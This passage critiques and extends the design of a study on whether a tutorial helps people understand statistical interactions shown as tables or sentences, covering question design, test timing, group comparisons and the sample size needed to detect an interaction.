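The last question would identify people who confuse interaction with correlation. Some participants' questions should be about an additive model, such as the one with a price of 300 for the big house in a good location, so that "yes" is not always the right answer to the third question. The reversed house table, in which size adds more to the price in a bad location, would identify people who rely on what they know about real houses. Participants should also rate their own understanding, but separately from the test.

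Everyone would take one test right after the lesson and a second test two weeks later, with new models and no reminder of the tutorial. Half of each group should get the two sets of questions in the opposite order, which Ali and Peebles could not arrange in their classroom. Comparing group 1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6 would show what the tutorial adds for each display. Comparing groups 4, 5 and 6 would show the effect of the display without training.

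The tutorial might help people who see the table of effects but not people who see sentences, who may not need it. That would itself be an interaction, and detecting it would take a large study. For any two displays, measuring the difference in the tutorial's effect as precisely as its average effect requires four times as many people. Xuan and colleagues planned for about 53 people in each of their six groups, which would probably be too few to detect the interaction.
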